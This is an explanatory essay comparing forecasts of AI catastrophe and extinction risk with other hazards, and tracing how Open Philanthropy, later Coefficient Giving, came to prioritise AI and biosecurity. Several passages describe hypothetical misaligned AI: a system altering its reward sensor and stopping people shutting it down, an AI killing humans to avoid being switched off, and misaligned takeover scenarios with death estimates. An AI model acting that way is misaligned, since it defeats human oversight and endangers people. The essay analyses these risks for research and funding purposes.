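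The organisers could not reward participants in 2022 for accurate forecasts about 2100, because the outcomes won't be known for decades. For the distant questions, they therefore also asked participants to predict what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and rewarded those who came closest. This gives participants a reason to think hard, but someone can predict other people's opinions well and still be wrong about 2100.

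The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI risk?* (Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, 2023) gives the superforecasters' medians for 2100. The last column applies the break-even formula to these medians, so the earlier warning about subtracting medians still holds.

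| Hazard | Catastrophe | Extinction | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 22% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| Causes not due to humans, such as asteroids | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% |
| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% | 12% |

The figures for pathogens come from a separate survey after the tournament, because the institute's funders worried that open discussion of engineered diseases might spread dangerous information.

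AI again ranks higher for extinction than for catastrophe. Superforecasters thought AI was about half as likely as nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe, but five times as likely to cause extinction. The AI experts' medians were much higher, at 12% for an AI catastrophe and 3% for extinction by AI, which makes their break-even 33%. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports that the experts' median for extinction by nuclear war was 0.55%. So the experts also thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction, though their figures for both were more than seven times the superforecasters'.

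Unlike the participants in 2008, both groups thought that most AI catastrophes would leave survivors. Extinction accounts for 18% of the superforecasters' risk of AI catastrophe and 25% of the AI experts'. This makes the ranking more sensitive to the chance of recovery. By the superforecasters' medians, nuclear war is a greater threat to the distant future than AI if *r* is the same for every hazard and above 14%. Someone who accepts Rodriguez's figures of at most 3% would therefore put AI first, while someone who shares Jehn's doubts about a second industrial revolution might put nuclear war first, even if the two agree about both technologies.

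The experts' estimates warrant caution. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Half the experts dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas. The superforecasters' low estimates are no more reliable, since nobody has tested superforecasters on events 80 years away. In both groups, the participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower risk estimates. The top fifth of superforecasters by this measure put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.088%, about a twentieth of their 1.82% estimate for catastrophe from AI.

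The form of the question also matters. In a separate survey, members of the public estimated the chance of extinction to be about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", than when they answered in percentages. An institute employee, commenting personally, thought that the tournament's participants were less easily swayed, since most experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That may be right, but nobody tested it, and the problem affects extinction estimates far more than an estimate of a 4% chance of catastrophe. In an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, accepted that researchers don't yet know how to get good forecasts of very unlikely events.

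Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that months of argument between experts and superforecasters did not materially change either side's views. The two groups were proportionally closer on catastrophe, the lower threshold, than on extinction. For all causes together, the experts' median for extinction was six times the superforecasters' (6% against 1%), while their median for catastrophe was about twice as high (20% against 9%).

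A later project brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Karger gives their estimates for an AI disaster by 2100 as 25% for the worried group and 0.1% for the sceptics. When the question covered the next thousand years and included either extinction or a halving of the population with a large fall in well-being, the estimates were 40% and 30%. It isn't clear how much of this agreement came from the broader definition, because the period also changed. Much of it probably came from the longer period, since both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, and the sceptics mostly expected the danger to arrive later.

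The participants also divided up imaginary budgets before and after the tournament. Both groups gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 for "X-risk avoidance", and of 100 new researchers, even though the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely to cause a catastrophe. In a third question, they divided $50 billion for "catastrophic risk avoidance" in a world where nobody was spending anything on it. AI again came first, except in the superforecasters' final answers, where nuclear weapons overtook it. Hadshar and the institute suggest that participants saw AI as short of money at the margin, which is Shulman's distinction between the size of a problem and the value of the next dollar. The change from "X-risk" to "catastrophic risk" might have had some effect, but it can't fully explain the superforecasters' final answers, since they had put AI first on the same question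 before the tournament.

### Newer forecasts

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions could be checked, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both superforecasters and experts had badly underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts of low AI risk that depended on slow progress. It doesn't show that the higher forecasts were right, because forecasters' accuracy on the short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risk.

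Superforecasters had said that faster AI progress would change their answers. In the survey after the tournament, they put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 1% if human-level AI arrived by 2070, more than four times their unconditional estimate. Under the same condition, the experts' median rose from 2% to 6%.

The most recent figures make AI's rank depend explicitly on its speed of development. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026 the institute asked a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about two scenarios for 2030. In the slow one, AI is merely a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the AI experts' medians for an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years:

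| Deadline | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

If AI progresses rapidly, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, from any cause, at 15%, and the median expert attributes about two-thirds of that risk to AI. If progress is slow, AI's share is about 30%. Under the rapid-progress estimates, someone who prefers the broader label can therefore put AI first without believing that it will cause extinction or caring about the distant future.

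These results don't include forecasts of extinction, so they don show whether AI remains unusually likely to kill everyone. They do show how much higher the probabilities are at a much lower threshold. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. That threshold includes an accident that killed 50 people, which hardly anyone would call a global catastrophe. Respondents most often expected errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, followed by military systems.

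Other recent work sets the threshold somewhere in between. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. They gave 18 of these risks at least a 10% chance of causing "catastrophic" harm, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, if developers and governments carried on as usual. The financial figure is a hundredth of the larger threshold in the 2008 volume. MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap* puts "more than a million deaths" and an existential threat to humanity in the same top class, so an expert who feared a very costly cyberattack and one who feared extinction could have given the same answer.

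A high figure at that level is weak evidence of AI's rank, because other hazards have high figures too. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, put the chance of a third world war in the next decade at 15%, with individual forecasts ranging from 10% to 40%. Popular discussion blurs the thresholds further. People in the AI industry often give their "p(doom)", their estimate of the chance that AI brings disaster. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some of them mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation. Differences between their figures may therefore reflect how they define doom more than how worried they are.

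### Why AI might leave no survivors

Almost every reason to expect survivors after a nuclear war or a pandemic depends on the hazard not seeking out people in places such as bunkers and remote islands. Muehlhauser, whom Beckstead quotes, argued that superintelligent machines could "intelligently seek out and neutralize" people they correctly recognised as threats to their goals. Food stores and distance, which might save thousands of people from other disasters, would then give much less protection.

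The argument requires a machine with the ability to kill everyone and a reason to do it. Participants in the 2022 tournament disagreed about both. Those who thought extinction plausible mentioned engineered diseases, nuclear weapons, attacks on supply chains and technologies that don't exist yet, and pointed out that an AI might need to succeed only once. They suggested that it might kill people to stop them from switching it off. Sceptics replied that the logistics would be extremely difficult and that people would defend themselves. They also noted that millions of people live in very remote places, and that killing them would take a lot of effort and gain an AI little.

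This last reply works better against the worry that a superintelligence would hunt people down than against the worry that it would kill them through indifference. A few thousand herders in the mountains couldn't switch it off, so it would have little reason to pursue them. But it might still use up resources they needed, or cool the planet to suit its machinery. Like a large enough asteroid, it could then kill the survivors by changing the whole environment, without having to find them.

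Beckstead thought the exception for AI was debatable. People might use advanced AI to oppress others or upset the balance of power between states, which Beckstead considered arguably more likely than extinction by a machine with the wrong values. Such misuse would be a level 1 event if it killed hundreds of millions of people, and might change civilisation's course even if it didn't. A funder who agreed would have reason to work on both AI misuse and loss of control over AI.

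Evidence that AI can do great harm is not enough to show that it could kill everyone. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) insist on a separate argument for each step from the first failure to the last death. Because people are so widely scattered, anyone who predicts extinction must explain why governments would fail to stop the process and why no group would survive it. They don't estimate the probability of extinction, but their demand is fair. Muehlhauser's argument offers a possible explanation for why no group would survive, but does much less to explain why governments would fail.

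### Losing control without dying out

Shulman, commenting on Beckstead's essay, distinguished human extinction from the end of technological civilisation, a distinction that matters more for AI than for any other hazard. A pandemic that killed every human would also end technological civilisation, but an AI catastrophe might not, because the machines could carry on running mines, factories and power stations. Shulman thought that if AI caused a catastrophe, human extinction was substantially more likely than the end of technological civilisation. The main long-term loss would come from an AI civilisation that was worth much less than the one people might have had, or that eventually failed too.

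Recovering from such a takeover would also require regaining power, which survivors might have no way to do even with plenty of food and intact cities. Survivors of a nuclear war could try to rebuild because nobody else would be running the world. The probability of non-recovery, *r*, could therefore be close to 100% for an AI takeover. If it were, AI would contribute the full 2.13% to long-term risk on the superforecasters' 2022 medians, and nuclear war would contribute more only if its own *r* were above 52%. AI's contribution could be higher, because the 2.13% excludes takeovers that kill less than a tenth of humanity.

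Ryan Greenblatt tries to separate these outcomes in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AI systems took over, about half of the people now alive would die in expectation, and the chance of human extinction within 300 years would be about 25%. Greenblatt attributes most of the extinction risk to machines rapidly expanding their industry across the Earth, which would kill people as a side effect. The rest comes from killing during the takeover itself and from AI systems that for some reason want people dead.

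Greenblatt doubts that extinction is overwhelmingly likely, because sparing people might delay AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Even a very slight wish to keep humans alive might be enough, and Greenblatt thinks AI is about 85% likely to have one. That wish might come from training, or from the prospect of trading with aliens who care about humans.

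One commenter on the notes put the chance that AI would care even "a little bit" at no more than 10–15%, arguing that training good enough to make a machine care about actual people would probably have prevented the takeover. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin objects for a different reason: humans would fight back, so machines are unlikely to kill them merely by building over them. Levin therefore expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, and considers outcomes in between less likely. If Levin is right, nearly all the risk that AI kills billions of people is a risk of extinction, as it was in the 2008 survey's median estimates.

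If the chance of a misaligned takeover is 10%, Greenblatt's figures give an extinction risk of 2.5% and an expected death toll of about 400 million people (5% of 8 billion). But if nearly every takeover would destroy most of the future's value, the existential risk is close to 10%. Greenblatt thinks moderate disagreements about the number of deaths shouldn't much affect what people do, since a takeover would disempower humanity and probably make the future much worse in any case. That is true for someone who ranks dangers by their long-term effects, but a government trying to protect its citizens' lives might reasonably care a great deal whether a takeover kills 5% or 95% of them.

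Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, finds a similar pattern by a different method, comparing superhuman AI with past events it might resemble. The expected degree of AI control over the world was far higher than the estimated chance of human extinction, and the estimate for existential risk fell between the two. Freitas Groff calls the exercise rough and non-academic, and choosing the comparisons required a lot of judgement.

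AI leads the other risks by much more in Ord's estimates of existential catastrophe than in the tournament's extinction forecasts. Aird's (2020) database lists Ord's estimates for the next century as about 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics, and 0.1% each for nuclear war and climate change. AI accounts for more than half of his total of about 17%. He considers it 100 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe, while the superforecasters considered it five times as likely to cause extinction. Part of the gap may come from Ord's broader definition, which includes worlds where people survive without a future of their own. But Ord also thinks AI is more dangerous than the superforecasters do. He intended his numbers only to show the right order of magnitude.

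Other people's figures in the database vary so much that they hardly support any ranking. In 2015, for instance, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong estimated the chance of extinction or permanent collapse from several hazards. They gave 0.005% for nuclear war, 0.01% for climate change and a range of 0 to 10% for AI, so AI could rank first or last. Aird also warns that many of the estimators had read one another's estimates, so agreement between them is weak evidence.

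### Harm that builds up gradually

Nearly all these forecasts are about a disaster that happens at a particular time. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive view and finds it in Ord, who treats a catastrophe as "a single decisive event". Kasirzadeh proposes an alternative, the accumulative view, in which AI might cause many smaller harms that interact and weaken society's ability to cope, until a further shock causes a collapse from which society can't recover.

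AI systems could spread false information until people no longer trust one another or their governments, help criminals attack computer networks, put large numbers of people out of work, and let states watch everyone. None of these harms would threaten humanity's survival on its own. But a country with high unemployment and little trust in its institutions would find it harder to handle a cyberattack on its banks, and a banking crisis might then weaken it further. In Kasirzadeh's account, even a modest disturbance could eventually set off failures that spread through connected systems around the world.

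If AI causes harm this way, it looks much more like the other hazards. Like the pandemics and wars that worried Beckstead, it might leave survivors who never fully recover. Lesser disasters would then make up more of AI's total risk, which lowers its break-even and weakens the case for treating AI as a special danger of sudden extinction. Work on disinformation and surveillance would also count as work on existential risk. Many researchers treat those as separate ethical problems, and Kasirzadeh hopes the accumulative view could reconcile the two camps.

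The forecasts could easily miss such a process. A threshold of 10% of humanity dead within five years excludes a decline that lasts for decades, and so does a count of people killed by a superintelligence. By the time a collapse became visible, its immediate cause might be a war or a famine, and a forecaster might classify it as that instead.

Kasirzadeh shows that the accumulative path is possible, but not how likely it is. Slow damage also gives people time to notice and respond, which a sudden takeover would not. Societies have recovered from mass unemployment, propaganda and financial crises. The result would be an existential catastrophe only if something made the final collapse permanent, and we can't tell from the smaller harms what that would be. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point about gradually handing decisions to machines, which they say becomes an existential catastrophe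 only if people lose every realistic way of taking those decisions back.

The accumulative view exposes a problem with any ranking by hazard. In the 2026 survey, some forecasters who attributed most of the total risk to AI argued that it was becoming so involved in every path to disaster that a catastrophe without AI was hard to imagine. Others thought wars and pandemics would remain substantial dangers in their own right. If AI helped someone design a virus that killed a billion people, one forecaster might count the deaths under AI and another under engineered pandemics. The two hazards could then change places in the ranking even though both forecasters expected the same event.

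## How Open Philanthropy chose its causes under the global catastrophic risk label

A funder has to divide hazards into programmes even if forecasters can't agree on which disasters to attribute to AI. Open Philanthropy chose its main programmes between 2013 and 2016, starting from a list that had no separate entry for AI.

Karnofsky drew up the list in May 2013 as part of a broader argument. Karnofsky believed that economic and technological development generally makes the world better, and saw global catastrophes as the most worrying objection to that view. The list therefore covers anything that might reverse, halt or substantially slow the worldwide rise in living standards:

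1. More powerful technology, particularly nuclear weapons, biological weapons and AI, which could make wars, terrorism and accidents more dangerous
2. A natural pandemic, perhaps with help from resistance to antibiotics
3. Climate change
4. A slowdown in innovation
5. A shortage of some vital resource, such as oil, food or water
6. An asteroid, supervolcano or solar flare
7. An oppressive government with power over much of the world

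The fourth and fifth entries would look out of place on most lists of existential risks, unless the stagnation or shortage lasted forever. Karnofsky worried about a long stagnation partly because people's values might change if they stopped expecting life to get better.

Karnofsky thought there was quite a low chance that any of these would cause human extinction in the next hundred years or so. The first would require weapons far more destructive than any that existed, and someone to use them. Superpowers seemed unlikely to use a weapon that could destroy the human race, and rogue states and individuals had rarely got hold of the most powerful weapons. This reasoning treats AI as another weapon for people to use and doesn't address the danger Bostrom had described in 2002, a machine that pursues a harmful goal of its own.

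Karnofsky also gave a lot of weight to how good the future might be. He could imagine preferring development to stagnation even if development were equally likely to lead to extinction or to a brighter long-term future.

### From investigations to a ranking

GiveWell Labs, as the project was then called, next did "shallow investigations", brief looks at a subject that helped it decide what to study further. By February 2014 it had done them on climate change, asteroids, volcanic eruptions, nuclear weapons, antibiotic resistance, biosecurity, and atomically precise manufacturing (a form of nanotechnology), but not yet on AI.

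The project's overview of global catastrophic risks, from the same month, includes a rough estimate of the risk from natural disasters. Mass extinctions have happened about once every 100 million years, which suggests a chance of around one in a million per century, though the true figure might be ten or a hundred times higher or lower. The project guessed, with very limited confidence, that new technology was significantly more dangerous than natural disasters.

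The overview also gives a reason to work on catastrophes that doesn't depend on the far future. Governments and companies may have too little incentive to prevent an unlikely disaster whose harm would fall on everyone, so a philanthropist may find useful work that nobody else is paying for. Few people were working on such risks in general, and the largest groups, the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI, each had a budget of about $1.1 million a year.

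For 2014, Open Philanthropy set a "stretch goal" of making substantial commitments to causes within global catastrophic risks and US policy. It expected each commitment to involve at least one staff member for several years and a readiness to give $5–30 million a year. It later reported that it had met the spirit of this goal about a month late. By then it had decided to keep a longer list of good causes and wait for a strong grant or job candidate in one of them, rather than commit large sums to a few causes in advance. Within six months it hoped to be close to at least one "big bet", meaning a grant of $5 million or more or a full-time hire.

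Open Philanthropy published the new list in March 2015. Biosecurity came first, and the other four causes formed a second tier.

| Cause | Attraction | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | High risk of massive disruption, little philanthropic money | Complex enough to need a specialist |
| Geoengineering research and governance | Few people working on it | A specialist might have to persuade people to seek grants |
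| AI | Few people working on it | Unclear what other donors would leave unfunded |
| Geomagnetic storms | Possible damage to power grids | Conflicting claims about the size of the threat |
| Work on several risks at once, such as food security | One project might help against many disasters | No agreement on which food projects were promising |

Open Philanthropy used three main criteria: how likely a hazard was to cause "massive global disruptions to civilization" in the next century, whether useful preparatory work was going unfunded, and whether the cause suited a full-time specialist. None of these criteria mentions extinction or requires an estimate of the chance that survivors would never recover, so in this respect the method fits the broader label very well.

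Open Philanthropy did not rank the risks by danger alone. It considered biosecurity the most threatening risk on its list "with the possible exception of artificial intelligence", and put it first partly because it was the best suited to a specialist. Governments already spent heavily on preparing for disease, so a philanthropist might improve how public money was spent. Doing so required someone who understood many kinds of institution, from local health departments to intergovernmental bodies.

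Biosecurity also offered something close to Beckstead's dual focus, because some projects would help against natural pandemics soon and engineered ones later. Open Philanthropy thought visible short-run results might make long-run work easier to sustain, but worried that people might lose sight of the long-run mission.

Open Philanthropy had looked further into nuclear weapons but did not make them a priority. It gave a hazard lower priority if massive disruption was highly unlikely or if it had found fewer useful things to do that others weren't already doing. The second reason seems more likely for nuclear weapons.

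### What changed at Puerto Rico

Open Philanthropy had begun to investigate AI to find out what mainstream computer scientists thought of arguments like those in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. It paused the investigation when it learned that the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run group concerned with the risks and benefits of powerful technology, was planning a conference on the subject. Howie Lempel and Jacob Steinhardt attended for Open Philanthropy.

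The conference took place in Puerto Rico in January 2015. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), 79 people attended three days of talks and discussions, and 8,600 people signed the open letter on beneficial AI that came out of it. Elon Musk then pledged $10 million for research.

Open Philanthropy called the conference a "major update". The letter convinced it that a wide variety of experts believed AI might bring real risks as well as great benefits, and that researchers could usefully prepare for the risks now. The letter could support only a modest conclusion like this one, because a signature doesn't show whether the signer fears extinction, unemployment or unreliable software.

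The letter suggested that good researchers were willing to work on the problem, but Musk's $10 million was a large sum for such a small field and might leave little for another donor to do. Open Philanthropy therefore stayed in close contact with the institute while it invited researchers to apply for about $6 million of the money.

Nearly 300 applicants asked for a total of $105 million. Lempel reviewed the first-round applications with Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and now the head of the AI company Anthropic. They found more good proposals than Musk's money could cover, but fewer very strong ones than the institute's estimate had implied. In August 2015 Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000. The competition awarded about $7.1 million to 37 projects, or 7% of what the applicants had requested.

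Open Philanthropy's grant also solved a problem with Musk's gift. The institute had to spend the gift evenly, at $2 million a year for three years, which made it almost impossible to use the full budget if any of the projects were shorter than three years.

The competition covered much more than extinction. One project at MIRI dealt with keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values. Others dealt with the economic effects of AI, human control over autonomous weapons, and systems that could explain their decisions. Open Philanthropy welcomed this variety because it thought nobody could yet tell which research would matter.

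### How AI became a main programme

In May 2016 Open Philanthropy made AI a major priority. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016) introduced the term "transformative AI" for AI that causes a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity* made the case for the programme using Open Philanthropy's usual criteria of importance, neglectedness and tractability.

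On importance, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, and was more confident that it was at least 1%. The worst dangers were misuse of the technology, for instance to build a powerful tool for an authoritarian government, and accidents in which a capable system pursued a goal its designers had not intended.

Karnofsky illustrates the second danger with reinforcement learning, a method of training AI through numerical rewards. An AI system that plays a video game can earn rewards only by playing well. A much more capable system acting in the real world might discover that it could alter the sensor that records its reward, and then stop people from shutting it down or changing the sensor back. This would solve the problem as its designers had written it, but not in the way they wanted. The behaviour might not appear in tests, because a system would need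 enough ability and access to the world to carry it out.

Karnofsky's rough impression was that such accidents were not very likely, since people would probably take precautions. But the stakes were so high that AI was still "something of an outlier" in importance by expected value.

It was easier to argue that AI risk was neglected, because many people worked on AI but very few worked on reducing its risks. Musk had turned much of his attention and money to OpenAI, then a new nonprofit research company, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on a similar scale.

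Karnofsky's greatest doubt had long been about tractability. If transformative AI was many decades away, the technology might change so much that present-day research would be useless. Karnofsky attributed his change of mind to the new estimate of a meaningful chance of transformative AI within 20 years, and to conversations about technical problems that researchers could start on immediately.

Open Philanthropy had asked 35 AI researchers for such conversations and had held 25 by then. It met fewer strong sceptics than it expected. But a few prominent researchers it suspected were highly sceptical declined to talk, so the sample probably leaned towards people with some sympathy for the idea. Karnofsky also acknowledged that close advisers and the effective altruism community might have formed an "echo chamber".

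Open Philanthropy first committed mainly senior staff time to AI, although it was short of staff. The decision went against its usual preference for causes with good grants ready to make, since AI had few. It appointed Daniel Dewey, who had helped to run the 2015 grant competition, as programme officer. Open Philanthropy spoke of global catastrophic risk, but Dewey had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and been a research associate at MIRI, the institutions most closely associated with existential risk.

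The broader label did affect this programme in one way. Karnofsky expected Open Philanthropy to spend less effort on unemployment and inequality caused by AI, partly because they were less likely than misuse or accidents to be "a global catastrophic risk as we've defined it". He also thought they would probably develop gradually and that other people were already giving them some attention.

### Where the money went

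The first AI grant was about $1.2 million. The table shows Coefficient Giving's more recent commitments, from its update *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published around September 2026.

| Area | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |

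In 2024 and 2025 AI received five to six times as much funding as biosecurity, although biosecurity had ranked first in 2015. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI, slightly more than in all of 2025. Biosecurity funding has also grown quickly. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals Biosecurity* projected a total of more than $100 million for 2026, and the team passed that amount well before the end of the year.

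Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organisation gave over $1 billion across all causes in 2025. AI and biosecurity together made up about two-fifths of that, if the two documents count grants in the same way. The technical AI safety team's giving rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants.

AI giving grew in 2026, although Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, had warned in March that it might not increase dramatically that year, because staff might spend their time setting up organisations that could use more money later. After the warning, Coefficient Giving simplified its approval process and made much larger grants. The largest was $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation that will research AI alignment under Geoffrey Irving.

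Coefficient Giving is in a hurry mainly because it thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and because it expects new donors to enter the field and wants organisations to be ready for their money. The second reason also applies to other causes. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, reports that Coefficient Giving has committed $4.5 billion over the three years to 2028, including $1 billion for 2026, to the charities GiveWell recommends. AI funding has therefore not grown simply by taking money from global health.

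### A name for the worst pandemics

The label entered the specialist vocabulary of biosecurity. In 2017, Open Philanthropy's Yassif and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security were both working to define "global catastrophic biological risk". The term refers to a small class of biological disasters in a field that also deals with food poisoning, hospital infections and seasonal influenza.

Yassif's test was whether a disaster would permanently harm civilisation, while the centre's was partly whether people would lose control of it. A pandemic that overwhelmed every government for two years and killed tens of millions of people, yet left civilisation on much the same course, could meet the centre's test but not Yassif's. The centre's test is probably more useful to a health ministry, which can find out whether it has enough vaccines but can't easily estimate effects over thousands of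 years.

Open Philanthropy also used the phrase to describe grants. Longterm Wiki's *Altruistic Technology Labs — Work on Biological Risk Prevention* reproduces its account of a $440,525 grant to a new organisation for work on "global catastrophic biological risk prevention". The organisation's projects included tracing engineered DNA to its source and diagnosing a broad range of infectious diseases. Both could also help in an ordinary outbreak, so the phrase describes the disaster the funder had in mind more than the range of uses for the research.

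Some later work is more specific to extreme cases. Berger's letter mentions efforts to reduce the risk from mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life. A health department that planned only for familiar diseases might never consider them. The letter also sets out a four-part plan: protective equipment such as reusable respirators, buildings that resist the spread of disease, methods of detecting unknown pathogens, and rapid medical countermeasures.

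It's hard to tell how much of this focus came from the name. Biologists could have worried about engineered pandemics without it, and Open Philanthropy's money would have attracted researchers under almost any name. But a shared term lets a funder ask specifically for work on the worst cases, and lets a researcher explain why a project differs from ordinary public health.

### Longtermism, effective altruism and global catastrophic risks

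Open Philanthropy has not always used the "global catastrophic risk" label for its departments. In 2021 it promoted Berger to co-chief executive alongside Karnofsky and divided its work into "longtermism" and "Global Health and Wellbeing". Karnofsky kept AI, biosecurity and efforts to recruit more people to safeguard the long-run future. Berger took most of the rest, including global health, farm animal welfare and scientific research.

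Open Philanthropy explained only the second name. It had previously called Berger's portfolio "near-termist", which wrongly implied that the work placed no value on future generations. It said the two sides differed mainly in their evidence and goals. Berger's teams relied more on track records and expected recognisable results within about ten years. Karnofsky's teams judged grants by something like how much they raised the chance of a long-lasting, good future, and might have to wait decades to learn whether their main assumptions were right.

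By November 2023, Open Philanthropy had renamed its longtermist side the "Global Catastrophic Risks portfolio". In a newsletter that month, it advertised more than 20 jobs in the portfolio and announced that Berger had become sole chief executive and Karnofsky director of AI strategy.

By May 2024, Open Philanthropy had renamed its "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)" team "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". It recorded the former name on the team's page but gave no reason for the change. In the new description, it refers to risks that could endanger billions of people but not to the value of distant generations, so someone who rejected longtermism could accept it.

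The work still included support for effective altruism. Open Philanthropy's *Giving What We Can General Support* records a $600,000 grant to an organisation that encourages people to pledge part of their income to effective charities. Many of its members give to global health, but Open Philanthropy filed the grant under growing the community of people who work on global catastrophic risks. That makes sense if pledging leads some people to take an interest in these risks, though few outsiders would expect to find the grant under that heading.

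On 15 October 2025, Open Philanthropy renamed its AI programme from "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" to "Navigating Transformative AI". Its *AI Program Update* (2025) says the main reason was that some people had mistaken the funder for an opponent of AI or of technology in general. Open Philanthropy also wanted room to support work on the benefits of AI. Two lesser reasons were that the new name was shorter and that it described what the programme was for, not what it was against.

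On LessWrong, an online forum where many readers worry that AI could cause human extinction, Open Philanthropy added that its views on losing control of AI had not changed, and that it still found extinction by that route "scarily plausible". It said it would continue to spend the vast majority of the programme's money on reducing risk. The announcement for a general audience mentions danger to human civilisation but not extinction. Open Philanthropy apparently adapted its wording to each audience without changing its grants.

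When Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving a month later, effective altruism work focused on catastrophic risk moved to the Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund, and work focused on global health moved elsewhere.

### Did the label direct the money?

If Open Philanthropy had based its spending on everything the label covers, geomagnetic storms, geoengineering and climate change should all have received substantial sums. Climate change had its own entry in Karnofsky's list, and the other two were among the priorities in 2015.

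None of them became a main programme on the catastrophic-risk side. Shortly before it changed its name in 2025, Open Philanthropy listed four focus areas under global catastrophic risks: AI, biosecurity, forecasting and capacity building. Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* describes the fund for work outside the dedicated AI and biosecurity funds, though this fund also focuses mainly on AI and bioengineering. It has made more than 250 grants worth over $400 million, largely to strengthen research, careers and networks.

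Open Philanthropy also gave the other hazards some attention. In 2015 it was strongly considering a grant for geoengineering, and it paid a consultant, David Roodman, to investigate geomagnetic storms. But its AI work has grown from a single grant to a programme worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year, while its catastrophic-risk side has no comparable programme for geoengineering or geomagnetic storms.

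Neglectedness can explain Open Philanthropy's treatment of climate change better than its treatment of the other causes. The Skoll Global Threats Fund gave about $10 million in 2011, mainly for climate work, when the groups studying catastrophic risks in general had only a few million dollars a year between them. But in 2015 Open Philanthropy described both geoengineering and AI as promising fields with few people in them, so a preference for neglected causes can't explain why AI grew so much more than geoengineering.

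Hiring also explains a little of the choice. A specialist in geoengineering would have had to find people willing to do the research before making many grants, and Open Philanthropy wasn't sure this was wise. In AI, the Future of Life Institute had already attracted nearly 300 applicants, and Dewey knew both the organisations worried about AI and some of the leading researchers. The field still offered few ready grants in 2016, but Karnofsky decided to devote scarce staff time to it because Open Philanthropy was willing to build a field when it thought the stakes were high enough.

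The best explanation is therefore that Open Philanthropy's beliefs about AI changed. In 2013 Karnofsky mentioned AI in a list of dangerous technologies. Three years later, under the same label, Karnofsky considered AI exceptionally important and thought it had at least a one in ten chance of transforming the world within 20 years. Rapid progress has since persuaded others, including Berger, who spent most of the intervening years on global health and US policy. Berger at first doubted that the AI work was as important or tractable as colleagues thought, and repeatedly half-expected progress to slow down, but it didn't.

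Early grants may also have made later ones easier. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student-run summer programme for people who wanted careers in AI safety. The first cohort had five fellows. The programme, now called MATS, trains around 100 people at a time and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Those alumni can start organisations that need much larger grants. Similar investment might have expanded geoengineering research, so any present shortage of opportunities there is partly a result of the choice made a decade ago.

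A funder that called its subject "existential risk" would probably have chosen the same two main causes, AI and engineered pandemics, which have the highest figures in Ord's estimates for the coming century. Nuclear weapons did not become a main programme, though the broader label might have been expected to favour them. In 2022 superforecasters considered them the most likely cause of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. By 2026 Coefficient Giving's hiring notice for its catastrophic-risk teams described their responsibility in terms of catastrophes caused by "transformative AI or biotechnology".

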